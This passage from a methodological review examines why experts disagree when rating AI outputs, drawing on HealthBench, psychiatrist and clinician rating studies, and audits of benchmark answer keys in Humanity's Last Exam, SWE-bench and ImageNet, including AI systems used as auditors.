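Experts agree most when they can compare a specific part of the answer with something definite. For one specialist in Chinese medicine, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was about twice as high for the Western diagnosis as for the instructions on taking the prescription. In *LitReview Arena*, experts agreed 83.3% of the time on which draft better covered the important papers, 63.9% on which was better structured, and 55.6% on which made better suggestions for future research. These percentages match 30, 23 and 20 out of 36, so they may rest on only a few dozen comparisons.

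One result from Zhao and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. Experts agreed only 55.6% of the time on which draft's citations better supported its claims, although anyone with access to the papers can check this. A likely reason is that a draft contains far more citations than an expert will check, so two experts may have looked at different ones. Hwang and colleagues had the same problem because they let each expert choose which claims to check. In a follow-up, they gave 15 researchers individual claims with excerpts from the cited sources, and the automatic judge assessed the same claims. The researchers and the judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Both figures are higher than in the earlier settings, which suggests that some disagreement about whole reports disappears when everyone examines the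 same claim.

An expert can therefore often settle whether a diagnosis matches the record, whether a source supports a claim, or whether an essential topic is missing. Experts are much less likely to settle how serious an omission is, how cautious an answer should be, or whether completeness matters more than clarity. The evidence on the first kind of question is still incomplete, because none of these studies had several specialists independently check the individual claims in one long answer. Until a study does, we can't tell from low agreement on overall preference whether the experts disagreed about the facts or only about how much each flaw should count.

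## Why some items divide experts too

The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study answered the same question about the same AI replies, yet disagreed on a quarter of the replies. Experts who disagree like this may lack a fact they need, apply different standards, or give answers they would change on another day. More facts would help if one is missing, and more ratings would help if answers vary from day to day, but if the standards differ, someone has to choose one. Two 2026 studies of expert disagreement about medical AI show how these causes can be confused.

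### Where the variation lies in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing AI models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an AI response and one rubric criterion, which the physician marks as met or not met. In an invented example, the criterion might be that a reply to someone with chest pain tells them to call an ambulance.

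In 94% of cases, only two physicians gave a judgement. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin.

Borgohain and Mariathas first asked what makes one label differ from another. Their model is

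label = average + physician + criterion + remainder

| Part of the model | Share of the variance in labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient in general |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Responses meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The paper treats the remainder as noise in physicians' judgements, but the model has no term for the case itself. If every physician agrees that one response meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference also goes into the remainder. The published figures allow a rough correction. Two labels for the same case differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of one label. Disagreement on 22% of cases therefore contributes about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18, or 61%. About 23 of the remainder's 81.8 percentage points must be differences between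 responses that physicians agree on.

Physicians may have different standards even though their share is small, because one who is strict about emergencies and lenient about follow-up questions can still have an average pass rate. When the researchers allowed each physician a separate tendency on each criterion, the criterion's share fell by half, which suggests that individual physicians apply certain criteria in their own way.

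Borgohain and Mariathas then modelled whether physicians disagreed, rather than which label they gave. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, though physicians disagreed more often over criteria that called for a value judgement. The wording and length of the texts explained 1.2%. A model using such surface features had a 58% chance of ranking a disputed case above an undisputed one, where guessing would give 50%.

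### Missing facts and open medical questions

HealthBench also tags 8,526 of the cases by whether the user's message contains uncertainty. A separate group of physicians agreed on these tags. Uncertainty is "reducible" if the message is unclear or leaves out context, and "irreducible" if the medical question itself is open.

| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
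|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement (the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement) are 2.55 times as high when the message is incomplete or unclear as when there is no uncertainty. The chance of a split is 28.0% in the first case and 13.2% in the second, which gives odds of 0.39 and 0.15. A different set of tags gave a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

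Open medical questions made no measurable difference, which is surprising because people usually mean these when they say that experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that gaps in information drive disagreement more than clinical ambiguity does, but there are other possible explanations. An open question can still have an obvious label. If trials of a treatment conflict and the criterion is that the response admits this, two physicians who know the trials will give the same judgement. The tags may also miss questions that some physicians think are settled and others think are open, which are probably the most divisive, because a message is tagged as irreducible only when physicians agree that the question is open.

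The tags also describe the user's message, but physicians judged one criterion at a time, and many criteria may have been unrelated to the open question. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so the true rate of disagreement on open questions could be anywhere from about 11% to 16%. That rules out an effect as large as the one for missing context, but not a small one.

The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, because physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with incomplete or unclear messages. The 3.4% figure understates the possible benefit of complete messages. If they had reduced disagreement in those cases to 13.2%, about 500 of the 1,640 disputes in this set, nearly a third, would have disappeared.

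It is uncertain whether complete messages would do this, because the study compared different messages rather than adding facts to the same ones. A physician judging a reply to an incomplete message often has to decide whether the AI should have asked for more. Across HealthBench, physicians disagreed most in the group about seeking context, where they disagreed on 30% of cases. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore come from different standards for when an AI should ask a question, as seems to have happened in Afrasyab's study.

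The paper also found that physicians disagreed no less when a case fell within their own specialty, but this test could easily have missed a real advantage for specialists. The researchers didn't know anyone's specialty, so they had a language model classify the cases by field and assumed that each physician specialised in the field where they had the most cases. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in that field.

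### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session with the rubric, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the AI stated its limits) to 0.30 for active listening when calculated for a single rater. Even for the average of all three raters' scores, it never exceeded 0.56.

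The paper's figures show slightly more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations than about suicide and self-harm, which the paper describes as the topics of greatest disagreement. Scores lay an average of 0.602 points from their mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. The difference between suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit disorder is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

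The psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction. Rater A gave an average score of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. B and C were much closer, with B higher in 37% and C higher in 31%. The widest gap was on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13, giving 332 of the 360 responses a 2.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and considered its boundaries adequate if the AI didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail them. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the AI said outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

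The researchers conclude that the experts disagree on principle and that better calibration could not resolve the conflict. The scores on boundaries are good evidence that A and C applied different rules, because C's scores almost always match C's explanation. But the rubric may have caused part of the disagreement. A score of 2 was for responses that had "no disclaimer" and also overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 was for responses that clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care. A response that recommended a doctor without mentioning that it came from an AI fit neither description. Asking about the statement and the recommendation separately might have produced nearly complete agreement. Whether an AI must state its role would remain an open question, but a developer could decide it once rather than have three psychiatrists judge it 360 times.

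Some of the paper's other evidence for a clash of outlooks is weaker than it looks. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the paper interprets as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant gap between raters can also produce a negative value. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1, although their scores never move in opposite directions. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little.

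The paper also says that C saw the most potential harm, because C's scores on the two harm scales averaged above 4.7. But on the printed scales a 5 means no harm, so C apparently saw the least. That undermines the claim that a single outlook led C to judge the responses both dangerous and inadequate.

Bunched scores can lower the ICC even when raters usually agree. This happened with two AI models that scored discussion messages in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026). Bunching can't be the main explanation for the psychiatrists, because A and C gave identical scores only a third of the time.

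Experts outside psychiatry also show low agreement about quality. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated answers to questions about patients' glucose readings. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.15 for a chatbot's answers and 0.05 for clinicians' answers.

Three raters are enough to show that certified psychiatrists can disagree this much, but not why. Each outlook belonged to only one person, so the study can't separate the effect of putting safety first from the effect of anything else particular to rater A. The researchers interviewed the raters after the ratings, to look for explanations of patterns they had already found. Nobody rated a response twice, and nobody tried to settle a disagreement. The researchers acknowledge, among the study's limitations, that further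 calibration might help. A stronger study would ask a larger group of psychiatrists to state their outlook in advance, then check whether those with the same outlook agree on new responses.

The psychiatrists may also have disagreed partly because they knew nothing about the user beyond what one message and one reply showed. B pointed out that each rater has to imagine who is receiving the response, and that two raters might imagine different people.

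### A detailed form for the same subject

Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which tested VERA-MH, a benchmark that measures how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians at Spring Health, the mental-health company behind the benchmark, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They judged five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 over all five aspects, while the equivalent figure for the psychiatrists was 0.15 over all eight qualities.

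Both studies covered suicide, so the subject alone doesn't prevent agreement. The most obvious difference is the form of the ratings. The Spring Health clinicians worked through 30 defined items, most of them about specific things a chatbot did or failed to do, instead of scoring a quality from 1 to 5. Their answers determined whether each aspect counted as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. Under the rubric's rule on boundaries, failing to remind the user that they are talking to an AI is suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A and C could both have applied that rule, whether or not they agreed with it.

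But the studies differed in other ways. The Spring Health clinicians trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also worked for one employer, and Bentley and colleagues warn that shared habits and policies may have inflated their agreement. The clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, so they had more information about the user than the psychiatrists, who read a single message.

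The automatic judges' results are some evidence that the form itself mattered. Four language models received the same items and instructions, and their alphas with the clinicians' majority ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. When the researchers added one of these models to the clinicians as an extra rater, alpha barely changed, at 0.76. The models had not attended the training or worked at Spring Health, so the written form must have conveyed much of the standard. To find out how much, researchers could ask both groups of clinicians to rate the same conversations, once with the form and once with five-point scales.

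Even with the form, all three clinicians gave the same rating in only 75% of judgements. When two clinicians differed, the most common pairing was "best practice" against "high potential for harm". Disagreement over one item can cause this because the most serious fault determines the rating. For instance, best practice requires a clear, direct question about the user's safety, while failing to clarify the risk counts as having high potential for harm. If a chatbot asks "Are you okay tonight?", two clinicians might give opposite ratings because only one considers the question clear, even if they agree about everything else in the conversation.

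### Experts who disagree with themselves

None of these three studies reports how often an expert would repeat a rating, so some of the disagreement they found may come from individual experts being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a category between harmless and cancerous tissue, the second reading matched the first only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's remainder, but they have no repeated judgements to check this.

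Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, measured how often clinicians disagreed with each other and with their own earlier grades. Six clinicians graded patients' home readings, such as blood pressure, on four levels of urgency. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 59.7% of readings. When each clinician graded 20 readings again, the grades matched 75.8% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 55% to 95%.

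Comparing the two kinds of agreement shows how much of a dispute is stable. Suppose that one expert would call a certain answer safe with probability *p*₁ each time they saw it, and another with probability *p*₂. The chance that they disagree is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first two terms together equal the average rate at which the experts contradict themselves. The last term is the stable difference between them. If both experts are at 0.5, they disagree with each other half the time, and each contradicts their own earlier answer half the time. If one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, they disagree with each other 82% of the time but contradict themselves 18% of the time.

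The same reasoning works with four levels of urgency. The clinicians in the study by Kim and colleagues disagreed with one another on 40.3% of readings and with themselves on 24.2%, so inconsistency could account for about 60% of their disagreement. The estimate is rough because each clinician repeated only 20 readings. Each of those readings also seems to have been shown five times, and if clinicians counted as consistent only when they gave the same grade every time, they were more consistent than the 24.2% figure suggests.

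Experts can be very consistent when the task has a defined threshold. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in tumour samples was above a cut-off. When they judged the samples again a day later, they gave the same answer for 95.9% of them with a cut-off of 1% and 91.4% with a cut-off of 50%. The pathologists had just been trained and may have remembered some samples, so these figures probably overstate their consistency in ordinary work.

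### Telling the causes apart

Repeated ratings can identify inconsistency, but they can't show whether a stable difference between raters comes from knowledge or from standards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* illustrates this with two raters who each judge twice whether a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures. One labels the claim true both times, while the other, who lacks medical knowledge, labels it false both times. Two raters with different standards would produce the same pattern when judging how cautious an answer should be.

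To distinguish them, a researcher has to change something between the first rating and the second.

| Why experts differ | They rate the item again unchanged | They all receive the missing facts | They all receive an explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lack information | They usually repeat their answers | They agree | They still differ if the rule depends on the missing facts |
| They apply different standards | They repeat their answers | They still differ | They agree, though some may object to the rule |
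| They are inconsistent | Many change their answers | Answers still vary | Answers vary less if the rule is easy to apply |

For Item B, the AI answer about a parent with dementia, a researcher could ask twenty clinicians to rate the advice twice, a few months apart. If most of them repeat their ratings and the group stays evenly split, inconsistency isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The researcher could then add that the parent forgets the news within minutes. If the clinicians now agree, they had been imagining different parents. If they stay divided, the researcher could ask them to assume that avoiding distress matters more than honesty. If they agree then, they had been weighing the two differently.

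The facts and the rule should each go to only half of the clinicians, because some people will change their answers on a second reading whatever they are told. The causes can also overlap, since missing facts can make a clinician look inconsistent. A clinician who imagines a forgetful parent in March and a lucid one in June will give different answers, even though one more sentence about the parent would have made them the same.

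## Expert audits that separate wrong answers from ambiguous questions

Few experiments change the facts or the rule between two ratings, but benchmark auditors do something similar. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems, with an answer key that records what counts as correct. When a capable model keeps missing a question, the model, the key or the question may be at fault, and an auditor asks new specialists to find out which. The auditor can correct a wrong answer in the key, called a label error, but changing the key doesn't fix an ambiguous question, which has more than one defensible answer.

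### How an audit works

Auditors first choose which items to check, and a random sample gives the fairest error rate. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on British public health guidance, and experts reviewed a random 800. About 5.5% of those were ambiguous or invalid, usually because another option was as good as the official answer. Even a model that had learned the guidance perfectly would have to guess between two good options on such questions, so its expected score would be only about 97%.

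Random checks use up specialists' time on sound questions, so many auditors first look for questions that are likely to be flawed. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of cities. If a model still didn't choose the official answer, a person checked the question. To test the method, they compared the questions it flagged with MMLU-Redux, an earlier audit in which experts had re-annotated questions from the MMLU test and marked the erroneous and ambiguous ones. Researchers used a simpler filter for the 2025 "platinum" versions of older benchmarks. They ran several models and inspected every question that at least one of them got wrong. This filter misses a question whose official answer is wrong if every model gives that same answer.

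Specialists then solve each suspect item, or check its recorded solution, and classify any fault.

| Fault | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | A physics solution that contains an impossible negative energy | Correct the key |
| Several correct answers | Two answers to a geometry problem that both give 37° | Accept both, or drop the item |
| Missing information | A coding task that omits a function name its tests require | Add the name |
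| Unclear question | A question that could concern either an algorithm or a program running it | Ask the author, then reword it |

The physics question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited. It concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the gap that another electron has left in a semiconductor. The corrected figures fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material, in which the binding energy of level *n* is *R* / (*n* − ½)². The first level has a binding energy of 2 electronvolts, so *R* is 0.5 electronvolts, and the binding energy of the third level is 0.5 / 2.5², or 0.08 electronvolts. The original solution confused the binding energy with other quantities and gave a negative *R*. A physicist who knows the formula can settle this question in a minute.

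Land and Bikel (2026) give the geometry example in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. One angle of a triangle is 93°, and the exterior angle at another corner is 130°. An exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so the missing angle is 130 − 93, or 37°. The benchmark task is to choose the better of two answers, but both give 37° and differ only in layout, so a mathematician's expertise doesn't help in choosing between them.

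The coding task, from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails.

The unclear question is also from Humanity's Last Exam. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose each word and a target model accept it with probability min(1, *P*target / *P*draft). The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. In theory the two probabilities are equal, so the rate is exactly 1. On real hardware the two steps round numbers slightly differently, so the original answer was a rate below 1. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1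 and classified the fault as a wrong answer. But an engineer who measures acceptance rates could defend the original answer, and would call the question unclear unless it specified the theoretical or measured rate.

Auditors also need a way to settle their own disagreements. For the items they repaired, Zhai and colleagues had two outside teams propose corrections independently, and in-house experts then chose between the proposals or combined them.

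### Three error rates for the same exam

Humanity's Last Exam sought questions that current models failed, and its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Both choices let errors through. FutureHouse, a research company that builds AI systems for science, later checked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. Published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of them, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

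The exam's creators ran their own review, reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to reject an answer. The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers could therefore explain much of the difference between 18% and 29%.

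The number of dissenters is also a poor guide to who is right. Phan and colleagues note that one reviewer who knew of a decades-old paper could settle an item. If the others hadn't read that paper, a majority vote would have discarded the only informed answer.

In the most thorough check, Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the written explanation, which don't affect a model's score. Correcting the questions and keys raised most models' scores by 30 to 38 percentage points on the affected questions and by 8 to 10 points on the full set of text-only questions. For most models the second gain is about 26% of the first, so if scores on the other questions didn't change, about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or key that the auditors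 corrected.

The size of the gains is weaker evidence that the new keys are right, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faults and propose corrections. A new key may sometimes agree with the models because their answers influenced it.

### Coding tasks whose tests reject correct work

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems in open-source software. The system gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the original programmers fixed it. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests taken from the original fix. These tests serve as the answer key, but they can reject a good fix or accept a bad one.

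In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and released the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. In an audit published in February 2026, it re-examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify, and in 26 they checked for features that it didn't mention. For instance, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

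The second review therefore reversed the first on 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. It had twice as many reviewers. It also looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults are more likely, so the 59.4% figure shouldn't be applied to the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the successor's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The two reviews found overlapping kinds of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the most common verdict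 among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark, and among the agents for 4.1%.

Two other teams have since repaired tasks from the same set of 731. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a larger revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. For this revision, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the tasks that AI auditors had flagged.

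| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks with a fault, out of 731 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents and a researcher | 200 (27%) | Broken tasks among the suspects |
| OpenAI's engineers | 249 (34%) | Broken tasks among the suspects |
| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | 102 (14%) | Revisions to tasks with reported problems |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Any repair to a particular task, or its removal |

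The last figure is high mainly because it includes 247 tasks whose main fault was in the grading software or its environment, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Without those and 21 miscellaneous cases, 212 tasks remain, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may not have identified the same tasks.

Dan and colleagues also used a good test for missing information. After one engineer added a requirement to the instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a fix from the new text alone. The team kept the revised instructions only if this fix passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the instructions are sufficient for at least one competent reader, though another might still interpret them differently and fail.

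### Finding wrong keys from models' mistakes

Land and Bikel looked for faults without reading the questions. They collected the answers of 114 AI models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and applied item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. The probability that a model matches the key is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

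Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key and *d* is the chance that a very strong one does.

A sound question should have *d* near 1, even if it is hard. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models may match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. With *d* = 0, the formula becomes *c*(1 − σ), which falls as ability rises. They flagged the 874 questions that *d* = 0 fitted better.

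Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. But there were about 18,000 unflagged questions, and 3% of those is about 550, so the method found only a little over half of the faulty questions.

For these percentages, GPT-5.4 rather than a specialist decided which keys were wrong, by combining the judgements of several strong models. Since the method flags questions on which strong models reject the key, some of the 95% only reflects agreement among strong models. Land and Bikel didn't trust this procedure on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, and assumed that all the keys there were correct.

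*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) has better evidence, because two teams had independently relabelled all 50,000 photographs it used. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a picture. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of the main classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%, and on a second set, ImageNet-V2, it was 67%.

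Guo explains the increase with a simple formula:

share of survivors with a wrong label = π*c* / *f*

Here π is the share of all images with a wrong label, *c* is the share of those images that every classifier misses, and *f* is the share of all images that every classifier misses. (This *c* is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) With π at 11.1%, *f* at 3.8% and a result of 61%, *c* is about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 1.7%. An image with a wrong label is therefore about twelve times as likely to be missed by every classifier as a correctly labelled one.

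Anyone who makes a hard benchmark by keeping the items that models fail risks collecting faulty items. Of the images that survived this kind of filtering, only 11% had a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier could name. Most of the rest had wrong labels or showed several objects. The same effect may explain part of the high error rate in Humanity's Last Exam, which also selected questions that models failed.

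### When a second auditor reaches a different verdict

The two ImageNet relabellings agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of images, but most of that agreement is on labels that are right and easy to confirm. The original label is marked wrong for 11.1% of images in the newer relabelling and 15.7% in the older one. If they differ on 14%, only about 6.4% of images are marked wrong in both. Roughly four in ten of the labels marked wrong in the newer relabelling are therefore marked right in the older one.

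Audits of database questions differ even more. In these benchmarks, a model must turn an English question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) note in *SALUS* that earlier audits of one such benchmark, BIRD, put its error rate at anywhere from about 7% to just over 50%. They examined 200 BIRD questions themselves and found 68 errors. BIRD's maintainers had meanwhile run a quality review led by five doctoral students and engineers from industry, but 47 of the 68 items were unchanged in the version they released afterwards. The count alone doesn't show whether the maintainers overlooked those errors or judged the answers acceptable.

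Whether an unlabeled object counts as an annotation error can depend on the threshold used. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least 11 people judge each object in several sets of photographs. In COCO, a set of everyday scenes, they counted 16,219 objects that the original annotators had missed. They counted objects of any size, as long as the judges' combined votes gave one class a probability of at least 50%. When they required 80% and ignored small objects, the count fell to 2,685. A blurred shape in the background can therefore be an error under one rule but not the other, based on the same votes.

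The auditors' specialities matter too. *HLE-Verified* repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where its auditors thought they could check answers reliably. Among the questions that hadn't passed the first stage, more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid. In engineering and the humanities, only 22% to 27% were, and the auditors marked most of the others as uncertain rather than wrong. Engineers might have sorted many of the uncertain engineering questions into right and wrong. *HLE-Verified* allows for this by recording why each question is uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

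Two auditors can agree on every fact about a task and still record different faults if they trust different documents. Suppose a coding task's instructions conflict with its tests. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions if those were wrong, but if the tests were wrong, they discarded the task rather than change the tests. An auditor who always trusts the tests would keep every such task and rewrite the instructions.

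### AI systems as auditors

Most of these audits already depend on AI systems to find suspect questions, and specialists usually confirm the AI's findings. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 249 of the 286 tasks that the filter flagged (87%) to be broken. They formed their own view first but could then read the AI's analysis, which may have persuaded some of them. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the AI auditors' findings on 45 of 200 tasks. More than half of the rejected findings were that the instructions gave away the solution, which is partly a judgment about how much help is too much.

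High confirmation rates don't show how many faults the AI missed. Of the 119 tasks to which Dan and colleagues added an unstated requirement, only 25 came from complaints that engineers had confirmed, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set. Guo's two AI judges did worse on ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs. A person put the rate of wrong labels there at 10%, while the judges found wrong labels on 4.0% of the images and missed most of the errors the person found.

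A model can also overlook a fault because it has seen the answer, in which case its agreement with a key is no evidence that the key is right. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the task had left out. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the keys they considered wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them.

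Agreement among several models is better evidence, but only if they make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, all four will be wrong at most 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). They call this assumption illustrative. Models trained on the same websites can share a misconception, just as experts can learn the same error from a textbook.

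Some auditors therefore require evidence that others can check. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audited 2,265 programming tasks. If either system flagged a task's tests as likely to reject a correct solution, it had to write such a solution and run the tests on it. The systems reviewed each other's evidence and debated 374 tasks, mostly ones where their ratings differed or were uncertain, and cleared 171 of them. They concluded that 1,091 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Both systems upheld that verdict on 963 of these tasks, and only one did on the other 128.

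Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative solution, but not that the alternative does what the instructions ask. That still depends on how the instructions are interpreted, which probably explains why some verdicts remained contested. *Veritas* (2026) tried another safeguard by giving its AI auditor one grading program written to be correct and one with a deliberate defect. The auditor then examined the official graders for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and test runs confirmed that 27 of them accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.

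### When a machine settles what experts could not

An expert-divided item is one that some experts labelled differently, given the time and tools they had. Their disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer.

Suppose ten mathematicians split evenly over whether a statement in a benchmark is true. An AI system then produces a formal proof, written precisely enough for a simple program to check every step, and the program accepts it. The mathematicians no longer need to trust the system or one another, and only have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the benchmark. Their earlier uncertainty was irreducible relative to asking more mathematicians for a quick opinion, but epistemic once the acquisition class included a search for a proof. They did disagree, but their disagreement is no longer a reason to treat the question as ambiguous.

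A system that gives only an answer is less useful, even if it is right more often than any of the ten. They would have to decide how far to trust it on questions where they can't check it. If it also gives a derivation, a reference or a program to run, they may be able to confirm in minutes an answer they couldn't have found in a week. Ease of checking matters for Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers could skip any solution that took more than five minutes to verify. Some answers there may have been disputed only because they were hard to check.

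Neither a proof nor a stronger system would settle the question about speculative decoding. A proof can show that the rate is exactly 1 in theory, and a measurement can show that it is slightly less on a particular machine, but only the question's author knows which rate they meant. For Item B, the advice about a parent with dementia, a better-informed system might provide data on how often such parents remember being told of a death, which could change some clinicians' minds. If clinicians still disagreed about whether honesty matters more than comfort, the system's answer would only add another opinion.

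## Signs that experts will settle a contested item

An audit identifies which items specialists can settle, but only after someone has paid the specialists. A developer with thousands of contested items would like to know sooner, using lay votes, raters' comments and AI outputs, which all cost much less.

### Rater ability and item clarity

Whether a rater gives the right label depends on both the rater and the item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), put the two into one formula. A rater of ability *a* is right about an item of clarity *b* with probability

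1 / (1 + exp(−*ab*))

A rater with an ability of zero is right half the time on every item. On an item with a clarity close to zero, even the best raters are right only slightly more than half the time.

Suppose that lay raters have an ability of 0.5 and experts have an ability of 4. The table compares two items.

| Clarity of the item | A lay rater is right | An expert is right | Ten lay raters split 5–5 | Two experts agree |
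|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 96% | 20% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 55% | 25% | 50% |

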